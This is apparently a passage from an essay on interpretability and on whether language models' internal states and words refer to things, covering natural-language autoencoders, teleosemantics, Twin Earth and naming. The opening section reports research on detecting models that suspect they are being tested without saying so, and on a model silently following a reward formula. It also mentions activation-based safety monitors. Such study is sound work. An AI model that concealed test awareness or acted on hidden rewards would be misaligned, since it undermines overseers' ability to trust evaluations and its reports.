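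The researchers may simply have pushed the word "mouse" into the model. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. They took this as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like an extra instruction, and that a state could influence the choice without being a belief. They are right that the experiment doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, but it does show that the model uses the state, which a probe alone can't show. The effect was also fragile, since the original behaviour did not reappear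 when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

The same disagreement affects the most important application, which is detecting when a model suspects a test without mentioning it. The researchers took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts would behave the same way, even if the model had no belief about tests.

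The NLA receives only one activation, not the prompt. But the activation carries much information about the prompt, so an NLA might infer the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that a language model with the full text would probably do well on most of their accuracy tests. Their better evidence comes from cases where the text was not enough to explain the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

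In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests for this problem using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. Across 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The NLA therefore recovered information that the model had encoded but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the test would show little about a model that capable.

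In another test, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then checked whether the NLA's description had revealed the mark's influence. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and better NLAs did not score higher. This may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

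Further training can make an NLA less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that performance on some tests, such as naming a method that Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem, peaked early and then declined while the reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection. A short final phase of training that penalised false claims made the descriptions more accurate, but when the researchers applied the penalty throughout training, the verbaliser became vague and hedged its claims.

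Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless committed heavily to tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team was moving away from its old goal of fully explaining how networks work, towards safety research that could produce useful results within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some of the monitors that Anthropic uses on its working systems now rely on methods for translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

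## What could make an internal state be about something in the world?

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a language model that appears whenever the model reads about Paris. Strengthening it makes the model bring Paris into answers about other subjects, and suppressing it leaves the model unable to say where the Louvre is. This internal state could be about the city, the word "Paris", or what people tend to write when the city comes up. These almost always go together in the training text, so a probe that detects one will usually detect the others.

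Philosophers have long asked the same kind of question about brains. Most look for an answer in relations that don't already involve meaning, such as causation, resemblance and history, since assuming meaning would make the explanation circular. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein review the leading theories of this kind and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. They leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. Their survey is good evidence that the models represent something, but it doesn't settle what the Paris state represents, because the theories can disagree about that even when the state meets all their conditions.

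### Information and causes

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition in 1981: under suitable background conditions, a state s carries the information that p if and only if

P(p given s) = 1

Others require only that s makes p more probable. On the strict definition, a state can't carry the information that p when p is false, so Dretske had to explain mistakes another way. He proposed that a state's content depends on what it carried information about when the animal finished learning to use it. After that, the state can misrepresent by occurring when its content is false.

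A language model has an unusually well-defined learning period, but its training text includes errors and fiction, so the looser definition suits it better. Under that definition, the Paris state carries information about the city, because if the Louvre had moved to Lyon in 1950, people would have written different things and training would have produced a different state.

As with causal chains, this doesn't settle which link the state is about, and information theory even gives the text an advantage. If the city affects the state only through text, then

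I(city; state) ≤ I(text; state)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A rule that a state is about whatever it carries most information about would therefore favour the text. But the same rule would make human vision about patterns of light on the retina, since everything people see reaches the brain through them. The rule is wrong, then, and something other than the amount of information has to pick out the city.

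Jerry Fodor added that a representation must affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Someone who thinks that the Louvre is in Paris and that Paris is in France should expect the Louvre to be in France. The interventions on Othello boards and on the Texas feature are evidence of such effects. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2023 experiment in which Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether improvised objects counted as, for example, mops. Like people, the model gave more weight to an object's physical structure and how someone used it than to why someone had made it. The reversal curse is evidence against such a resemblance. Even good reasoning wouldn't show that the Paris state is about the city, because a state that stood for what people write about Paris would support most of the same inferences.

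### A structure that could fit another world

A map of France represents France partly because the distances between its dots match the distances between the cities. Structural theories apply this idea to the mind. There must be a rule f that pairs internal states with things in the world and preserves the relations between them:

R(s₁, s₂) if and only if R′(f(s₁), f(s₂))

R could be closeness between two activation vectors, and R′ could be closeness between two cities. The experiments on colours, directions and places showed partial matches of this kind.

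Several rules for pairing the parts of a representation with things in the world may work equally well. A map of four identical towns at the corners of a square fits them just as well after a quarter turn. Real geography is less regular, which removes many of the alternatives, but the mathematician Max Newman pointed out a more general problem in 1928. Given enough objects, one can always define some relation among them that matches any structure. A match is significant only if the relation has to be a particular one, such as physical distance, and that requirement can't come from the structure alone.

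Piantadosi and Hill use relations differently in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning arises from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. On this view, the Paris state gets its meaning from its links to the states for France, the Seine and the Louvre, and from its contrast with the state for Berlin. To determine this meaning, someone would have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another, not just its design, training data or objective. This is another reason to reject the redescription fallacy.

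But the same roles could fit a different world, such as Putnam's Twin Earth. Suppose Twin Earth had its own city exactly like Paris and a library that matched ours word for word. If engineers trained the same network on each library, with the same random starting weights, the two networks would end up with the same weights and therefore the same conceptual roles. Yet if our network's Paris state refers to a city at all, it refers to ours, and the other network's refers to theirs, a difference that conceptual role can't explain.

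As their title suggests, Piantadosi and Hill can accept this. Conceptual role might explain what the two networks have in common, while a causal link explains why they refer to different cities. But the objection shows that their account alone can't solve the grounding problem.

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé raise a different objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They grant that a language model's states are systematically related, but deny that these relations amount to human meaning, because human concepts also connect to perception, action and social practices. Their argument shows that a model's concept of Paris differs from that of someone who has walked along the Seine. The model's concept would have no meaning only if all meaning required those further connections, and Piantadosi and Hill would deny that it does.

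### Content from history

Teleosemantic theories explain mental content in terms of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Animals still have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, on these theories, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and exists, or persists, because carrying the information was useful. The relevant history may be the evolution of a species or the learning of one individual.

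This explains how a state can be wrong, since a thing can fail to perform its function. A state can even be wrong most of the time. When an animal runs from every rustle in the grass, the cause is usually the wind. But the state that makes it run may still represent predators, because running saved its ancestors on the few occasions when there was one. Davidson's interpreter, who assumes that most beliefs are true, would probably misread this animal.

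A state's history doesn't always determine a single content. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving objects, most of which are flies. Its internal state might represent flies, food, or small, dark, moving things, and its history of successful meals fits all three. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. That seems reasonable for the frog but is harder to accept for a language model, because the grounding problem is precisely whether the model's states represent, for example, a city or what people write about the city.

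### The vector grounding argument

In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models. Their argument has four steps:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so.
2. Some states in language models carry information about things outside language.
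3. Training gives some of those states the function of carrying that information.
4. Those states therefore refer, and the sentences they help to produce have a meaning that doesn't depend on a reader.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the claim about information by pointing out that people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat a language model as one more link in the chain by which people pass on information. In their 2026 blog post, they acknowledge that models differ substantially from animals because they depend entirely on such chains.

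The claim about function is harder to defend, because a model's immediate task in pretraining is to predict tokens, and success at this depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this proximate function from ultimate functions, the broader things a model achieves by predicting tokens. A state's ultimate function might be to help the model describe the world correctly.

Their main example is training on human preferences. Suppose judges compare two replies to a question x and prefer y₁ to y₂ solely because y₁ is more accurate. One common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model's weights to increase

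log σ(β [log (P(y₁ | x) / P₀(y₁ | x)) − log (P(y₂ | x) / P₀(y₂ | x))])

P is the probability that the model now gives a reply, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. The whole quantity rises when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other one.

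France affects this formula only through the judge, who prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" because of a fact about France. The states that help the model answer "Paris" therefore persist partly because of that fact, which gives them a standard of success outside language. A model can fail to meet this standard and still have states that refer, just as the animal in the grass can.

This argument works only where accuracy determined the judges' choices. If the judges all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour states that led to "Sydney" because of the judges' opinion, not the facts. Judges may also prefer a reply because it sounds confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a related limit, claiming grounding only for subjects on which training emphasised accuracy. Questions about Paris probably came up often, but for a village that no judge ever considered, the state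 may have survived only because nothing in training changed it.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that a relatively marginal stage of training can't be what makes a system's states about something, since that stage isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive results without any. This is a good reply, but it has the odd consequence that the Paris state might come to refer to Paris because of the later training while hardly changing during it.

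### When prediction might be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining alone can sometimes give states a function that involves the world. People can describe any situation in many ways, so a model can save space by representing the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. For example, if there are 200 cities and 50 ways to say which country a city is in, memorising every sentence would take 10,000 entries, while storing each city's country and the 50 sentence patterns would take 250.

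Pretraining rewards this kind of economy because predicting text better is equivalent to compressing it better. A token the model gives probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to store, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 takes 1. If the text comes from an orderly world, the most compact way to store it will often follow that order.

Othello is their clearest case, because the legal moves in every transcript depend on the board. Ordinary language has looser rules, so they expect this to happen only in limited areas of it. Prediction also rewards common mistakes. If most writers repeat the myth that Napoleon was unusually short, a state that leads the model to repeat it helps the model predict text. Pretraining can therefore select a state for tracking the world only where people's writing tracks it too.

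They suggest that examples in a prompt could be another route. In Patel and Pavlick's colour test, for instance, success depended on what the colours look like. The model's weights don't change, but some research suggests that a network can perform a form of optimisation while it processes a prompt. If so, the examples may select activation patterns that suit the task. It is unclear whether this brief process is enough like evolution or training to create a function.

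### Images, bodies and agents

On this account, a language model can refer to things in the world without a camera or a robot body, because a text-only model can acquire the right functions from feedback on accuracy. Adding a camera or body doesn't guarantee reference, since the equipment may play no part in selecting the model's states. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model broke instructions into steps and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body added nothing to what the model's states referred to.

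RT-2, a later robot model, learned to turn images and instructions into actions that achieved physical goals. Internal states that helped it pick up a cup could persist through training because they tracked the cup. In their 2026 reflections, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, the most interesting recent cases. These systems' training combines perception with action and success, so it selects states that help produce a particular result in the world.

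They are more doubtful about CLIP because it was trained only to match photographs with captions. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about Othello. Whether a caption about a dog fits a photograph normally depends on whether there was a dog in front of the camera, so tracking dogs is an efficient way to do the task. If training a model to predict moves can select internal states that track the board, then training one to match captions should be able to select states that track dogs.

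In an agent, it can be unclear which part of the system has the content. Suppose an assistant saves a note that its user lives in Paris, then reads the note a week later and books a train there. The content might belong to the model's activations, to the note, or to the whole system over that week. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. They also think the best theory for neural networks may differ substantially from those developed for animals. It would still have to distinguish content from correlation, explain errors, identify which states have content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states.

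### Does the model only borrow its grounding?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé reject the claim that language models have solved it and formally compare how people and models arrive at statements about the world.

For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and let P_AI(h) be the set that a reader draws from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

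P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is a sound answer, even though it leaves out water. Adding "soil" makes the answer unsound, and therefore a hallucination by the paper's definition. Refusing to answer is always sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

Floridi and colleagues draw a diagram in which people have a further connection to the world, through experience, that language models lack. They conclude that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. The model inherits the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, but "inheritance is not possession". Adding photographs doesn't help, in their view, because people make photographs too. They argue that robots have the same problem, because robots process sensor data and lack human experience.

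This conclusion follows from the decision to draw an experience arrow for people but not for models, and to treat interpreting a model's output as something only a reader does. The mathematics does not prove it. Their argument about robots is also hard to square with brains, which receive the world as nerve signals. They could reply that people consciously experience what those signals convey, but cells that detect edges seem to represent them whether or not the cells feel anything. And if a model inherits meaning, it may still possess that meaning, as people possess other things they inherit.

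They make a better point when they argue that a text-only model depends more on other people than a human reader does. A person who has never been to Paris has seen other cities, and can use what she knows of streets and rivers to understand what she reads. The model has no direct experience of anything. They also grant that any reference a model achieves is derivative, meaning that it comes through human texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that it comes this way, but the two sides disagree about whether a state can have a referent of its own when other people supplied every connection to it.

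### Reference as a profile

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that this debate relies too much on picturing a single hook between a word and a thing. We can't look inside other people to see whether their word "Paris" is attached to the city. We judge that they mean Paris because they can recognise the city under different descriptions, tell it apart from other places, accept corrections and go on talking about it sensibly. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile.

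A language model has to use context to select the relevant information about Paris. After "Paris is the capital of", it needs the city's connection with France. It needs information about the city's museums in a sentence about the Louvre, and about its recent history in a sentence about the 2015 attacks. "Paris, Texas" refers to a different place. If the model has a single internal state for Paris, that state is probably only part of the mechanism.

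Rhee traces how such distinctions get into the weights. Let z_v be the score the model gives to a possible next token v, and p(v) the resulting probability. The prediction error L changes with the score as follows:

∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − 1 for the correct token, and p(v) for every other token

Suppose the model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1 after "Paris is the capital of", and the correct next word is "France". The gradients of the loss with respect to their scores are −0.3 and 0.1, so training raises the score for "France" and lowers the score for "Texas". Each example raises the score of the correct continuation and lowers the scores of all the alternatives, and over many examples the model learns which uses of "Paris" belong together.

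Rhee cites an internal feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that models form profiles of particular things. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Although the model receives the bridge's name as several tokens, it had formed something that worked as a unit for the whole bridge.

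On this account, reference could come in degrees, since a system may have more or less of a profile. A model that only occasionally confuses Paris with Paris, Texas, would have more of the profile for Paris than one that can only complete "the capital of France is". An observer can test each ability separately. But a profile alone has the same weakness as a conceptual role, because the profile for our Paris would also fit its twin on Twin Earth. To rule out the twin, Rhee relies on the causal chain from our Paris through human practice and text to the model's weights. The profile then explains how the model uses that connection.

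### Where the verdicts differ

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case on which the theories disagree. Suppose a network's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained language model, so that the two systems would answer every question in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the accidental duplicate's states would refer to nothing, because they have no history connecting them to the world or giving them a function. Further training could give them a function fairly quickly.

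| What gives the Paris state its content | After text prediction only | After feedback on accuracy | In the accidental duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The city, but also the text about it | The same | Disputed, because it has no causal history |
| Matching structure | Whatever fits the structure | The same | The same |
| Conceptual role | A meaning, but no definite referent | The same | The same |
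| Selected function | Possibly the city | The city | Nothing |
| The system's own experience | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A profile inherited from human practice | The city, derivatively | The city, derivatively | Nothing, because it inherited no profile |

People accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because it has the wrong origin. Yet many find it hard to believe that two systems with identical insides and behaviour could differ in whether they mean anything. The duplicate is more troubling than the forgery because content is supposed to help explain what a system does, and here it makes no difference to any answer. A teleosemanticist can reply that content explains why the trained model's answers tend to be right, whereas the duplicate's are right only by luck.

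Nobody will ever come across such a duplicate, and an ordinary copy of a model isn't one, because its weights come from the original's training. But the case affects what an observer needs to know to work out what a state is about. If structure or conceptual role determines content, the weights could in principle be enough. If history determines it, someone who downloads a model without any record of its training could map every connection of the Paris state and still not know whether it refers to the city. The developer, who can check what the judges saw and why they preferred one answer to another, would be better placed to find out.

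## Do a language model's words refer if it intends nothing?

A road sign that reads "Paris 40 km" refers to Paris, although nothing inside the sign represents anything. A language model's sentences might likewise refer to things even if its internal states do not. The question of what makes a word refer is therefore separate from the question of what gives an internal state its content.

Most of the words a model uses, like "Paris", were already in use, but a model can also invent words. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draw a castle out of keyboard characters. It draws one with three towers and calls the left-hand tower "Orvane". Twenty messages later it writes "The flag is on Orvane", and the flag is on the left-hand tower. Nobody had used that name for the tower before the chatbot did, because the tower didn't exist until the chatbot drew it. Does "Orvane" refer to the tower?

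### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) gives an example that is evidence against the natural theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind. Luke, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. In fact Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke seems to have said something false about Peano, but if the theory were right, he would have said something true about Gödel.

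Saul Kripke explained such cases in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone names a person, others learn the name, and each speaker passes it on. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of speakers leads back to him, however little Luke knows about him. Putnam's Twin Earth supports a similar view of words like "water". These arguments made semantic externalism, the view that reference depends partly on a speaker's surroundings and community, the dominant position in the philosophy of language.

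Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to language models. Bender and Koller had argued that a model receives only the form of language. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words it receives have histories, and that "those histories suffice to ground the referents of those forms". If they are right, a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, as Luke's does, even if the model has had no contact with Peano, couldn't identify him and gets his theorems wrong.

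Kripke held that reference requires an intention as well as a causal history. Anyone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If a man hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, a causal chain still leads from his word to the emperor, but he is now talking about the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it. It might only be a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They see no clear argument for or against models having this intention.

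Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history can't determine what it refers to without speakers' intentions. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than the liquid on Twin Earth, because that liquid was never present when people on Earth used the word. But oxygen was present every time, so history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because what they mean by the word can vary. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but she may mean something narrower by "water" in a sensitive experiment.

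Quine's example of a rabbit and its attached parts raised the same difficulty for human speakers. Something about people, perhaps their intentions or habits, settled that "water" stands for the compound. A model that learned the word from them might inherit that meaning without settling it again. So the oxygen example shows that history alone can't give a word its first meaning, but it doesn't show what a newcomer must do to borrow the word. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require deferring to anyone, but he doubts either condition holds.

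The chatbot can't borrow a reference for "Orvane" from earlier users, because there are none. It would have to start the chain of use itself, and on Kripke's account that also takes an intention.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

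In their main example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the sports equipment. Yet most people would judge what she said to be false. Her intention fixed the meaning, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. Pronouns work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

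Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this affects all sentences, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention decides which variety she is speaking. Intentions have limits, though. Sita can't use that sentence to tell a group of Canadians about a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

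The intention can be implicit, without being a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the animal called a "bat" and another for the equipment with the same name. If her belief about the animal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have even this much, for several reasons. A model's tokens need not match the meaningful parts of words. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the club. The same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, so nothing about its vectors marks them as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

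These reasons are much weaker than the example of Sita. As with "bank", attention can give the model different activations for the two senses of "bat". If one of these activations has the right content and leads the model to write "bat", the model seems to meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an implicit intention. Researchers can test for this with interventions like the one that replaced Texas with California. The comparison with protein data would also count against brains, since neurons use the same kind of electrical pulse for sights and sounds.

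The randomness in a model's output is a better objection. If a model could as easily have answered "Lyon" as "Paris", it is hard to say which city it meant. Randomness matters less when the model is choosing a new name. Parents can pull a name out of a hat, and it becomes their daughter's name because they go on using it for her. Similarly, whether "Orvane" names the left-hand tower depends on whether something in the chatbot keeps later uses of the name tied to that tower.

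### Could history or inference replace intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But they side with Kripke about the case where Luke later names his own aardvark "Peano". Luke would need a new concept for the aardvark, and what he meant by the name would depend on which concept led him to speak. They deny that a model has concepts that could determine what it means by a name in this way.

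In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a version of externalism that doesn't require intentions. On their proposal, a name a system uses can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training in connection with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are named "Muhammad". If most of what a model learned in connection with the name came from a famous boxer, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a fair objection to a rule based only on training. An obvious repair is to also count what the chatbot has read during the conversation, such as the customer's file. "Orvane" requires the same repair, because no training text contained information about the tower.

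Internalists look for meaning in the relations among a speaker's own concepts. Baggio and Murphy give an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. The easiest word for an internalist to explain is "and", which Coelho Mollo and Millière allowed as an exception. A model might mean "and" by the word if its outputs follow the rules for inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B", and for inferring each of them from "A and B".

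Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this model with an AND gate, an electrical component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The pattern is the same, but the gate handles voltages and doesn't mean anything by them. The rules for "and" yield the meaning of the English word only if A and B are already things that can be true or false. If this is right, a model can mean something by "and" only if some of its other words have meanings.

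### How people learn from sentences that mean nothing

If a chatbot's answers mean nothing, we need to explain how people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do so with what they call ersatz meaning. People read a chatbot's answers as though a competent speaker had written them, even if they know that none did, just as they read the ant tracks that spelled "Paris". When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, she takes "bat" to stand for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. She chooses the interpretation she can expect to learn the most from.

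This explains how readers settle on an interpretation, but not why the sentence, so interpreted, is so often true. Sentences traced by ants would hardly ever be true. Part of the explanation has to be that training made the model's outputs depend on facts, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that, on their view, people don't learn from a chatbot the way they learn from a witness, and they leave open how people do gain knowledge from it.

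In the castle example, several readers could agree that "Orvane" stands for the left-hand tower and check the sentence about the flag against the drawing. But on this account the reference would belong entirely to the readers, so a reader who took "Orvane" for the middle tower would not have misunderstood the chatbot.

### A library that writes new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for a way to explain how a language model's outputs could have real meaning even if the model has no mind. They start from Alison Gopnik and her co-authors' idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have already said. In the version they call bibliotechnism, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their text comes from the people who wrote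 the training data.

A photocopy shows that a word can refer even if nobody intended to produce it. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the page blew into a faulty machine and nobody meant to copy it. The copied word needs only the right causal connection to the original.

But language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One draws single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints is a kind of copy and refers to the poet. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together by chance. Another program replaces the name in a sentence that someone wrote, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and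 perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves intelligibility, which takes more than preserving grammar because a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. They propose a rough test: a model trained on intelligible text should produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish should produce gibberish. Language models pass both parts, so their new sentences can inherit the meanings of individual words and the way those words combine into something meaningful.

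Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. A community that wrote the same texts as English speakers but meant very different things by them would end up with the same model, as would Twin Earth with its matching library. The same is true of a photocopier. A copy made in that community would carry the meaning its own author gave the text, which is how derived meaning ought to work. Lederman and Mahowald also point out that a photocopier responds only to low-level features of the page, such as ink, yet it still copies words.

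Ambiguity is a harder problem for the library view. Every word on a photocopy has one original, so a copied "bat" means whatever its author meant. A model's "bat" derives from many originals, some meaning the animal and others the club. It can inherit one of these senses only if the surrounding words made the originals with that sense influence the output more. That may well happen, but then the inheritance depends on how the model processes context, so the comparison with a photocopier explains less.

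### A name with no original

When a model invents a name, there is no original use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no training text used it for him. In their second example, the model names and then describes the parts of a picture made of keyboard characters. They didn't test this but thought such models could easily do it. This case is harder to explain, because the training data contain no earlier reference to the object under any name. "Orvane" is a case of this kind.

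People might still supply the reference in another way. The judges who trained the model could supply it through their feedback, but a model trained without such feedback could probably name towers too. The developers could supply it through a general intention, as a thermometer's maker intends each reading to stand for a temperature, even one that nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if "Orvane" referred in one case and not in the other.

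The user's intentions seem more relevant, since she asked for the drawing, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the names in the reply would still refer if a machine feeding the model random prompts had happened to produce the same request. They think the best option left for defenders of bibliotechnism is to appeal to the reader. But readers can find meaning where there is none. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have said anything in English.

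These objections depend on the judgement that "Orvane" would refer even if nobody had asked for the drawing. Someone who doesn't share that judgement can give a simpler account of ordinary use. A user who asks for a name may already intend to use whatever the chatbot offers, so the chatbot plays the same role as the hat. If the chatbot volunteers the name, as in the castle example, the user can still adopt it, and an ordinary chain begins with her when she asks what lies behind Orvane, meaning the left-hand tower. This account leaves out only the sentences the chatbot wrote before she started using the name. Such sentences matter more when a software agent labels a fault and uses the label for hours before anyone reads its notes.

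Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that the new names refer, but they also explore the opposite answer, that the model intends to refer to the tower. This follows fairly easily from interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many different circumstances, and those predictions are easy to derive. For example, the hypothesis that a woman buys coffee because she wants some is a good explanation, and it also predicts that she will stop after several cups. It is a bad explanation to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, since we have no other way to tell when the apple wants this.

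Some of a model's behaviour passes this test. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict these answers far more easily by supposing the model believes Lu is a professor than by working from its billions of weights. Similarly, supposing that a chatbot intends to use "Orvane" for the left-hand tower would let us predict where it puts the flag, which tower it redraws when the user asks for a taller Orvane, and what it says if she confuses two towers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have intentions, since otherwise we must change the theory of naming or deny that the names refer. The successful predictions are better evidence than the fact that the names seem to refer, because they would count even for someone with no opinion about whether "Orvane"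 refers.

### How much of a mind does naming take?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They no longer think that anyone should start from a theory of reference. They argue that whatever answers questions performs speech acts, that speech acts are actions, and that actions have intentions behind them. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

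The usual argument that language models lack grounding is that talking about the world requires meeting some condition, a model doesn't meet it, and so the model can't talk about the world. Cappelen and Dever start instead from the claim that ChatGPT can say that Paris is in France. They conclude that it meets whatever the conditions are, and that any theory that implies otherwise is wrong. Everyone reasons this way about people, since we are far surer that our neighbours can talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it.

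The difference is that nobody disputes the human case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the same answers about France by the reader's pretence, so describing the answers as things ChatGPT said assumes what they deny. Cappelen and Dever give great weight to the billions of interactions in which people have taken ChatGPT to understand them, and very little to what philosophers think about an imaginary octopus. But billions of people have also seen the sun appear to move across the sky, and a large number of judgements helps only if they don't share a source of error.

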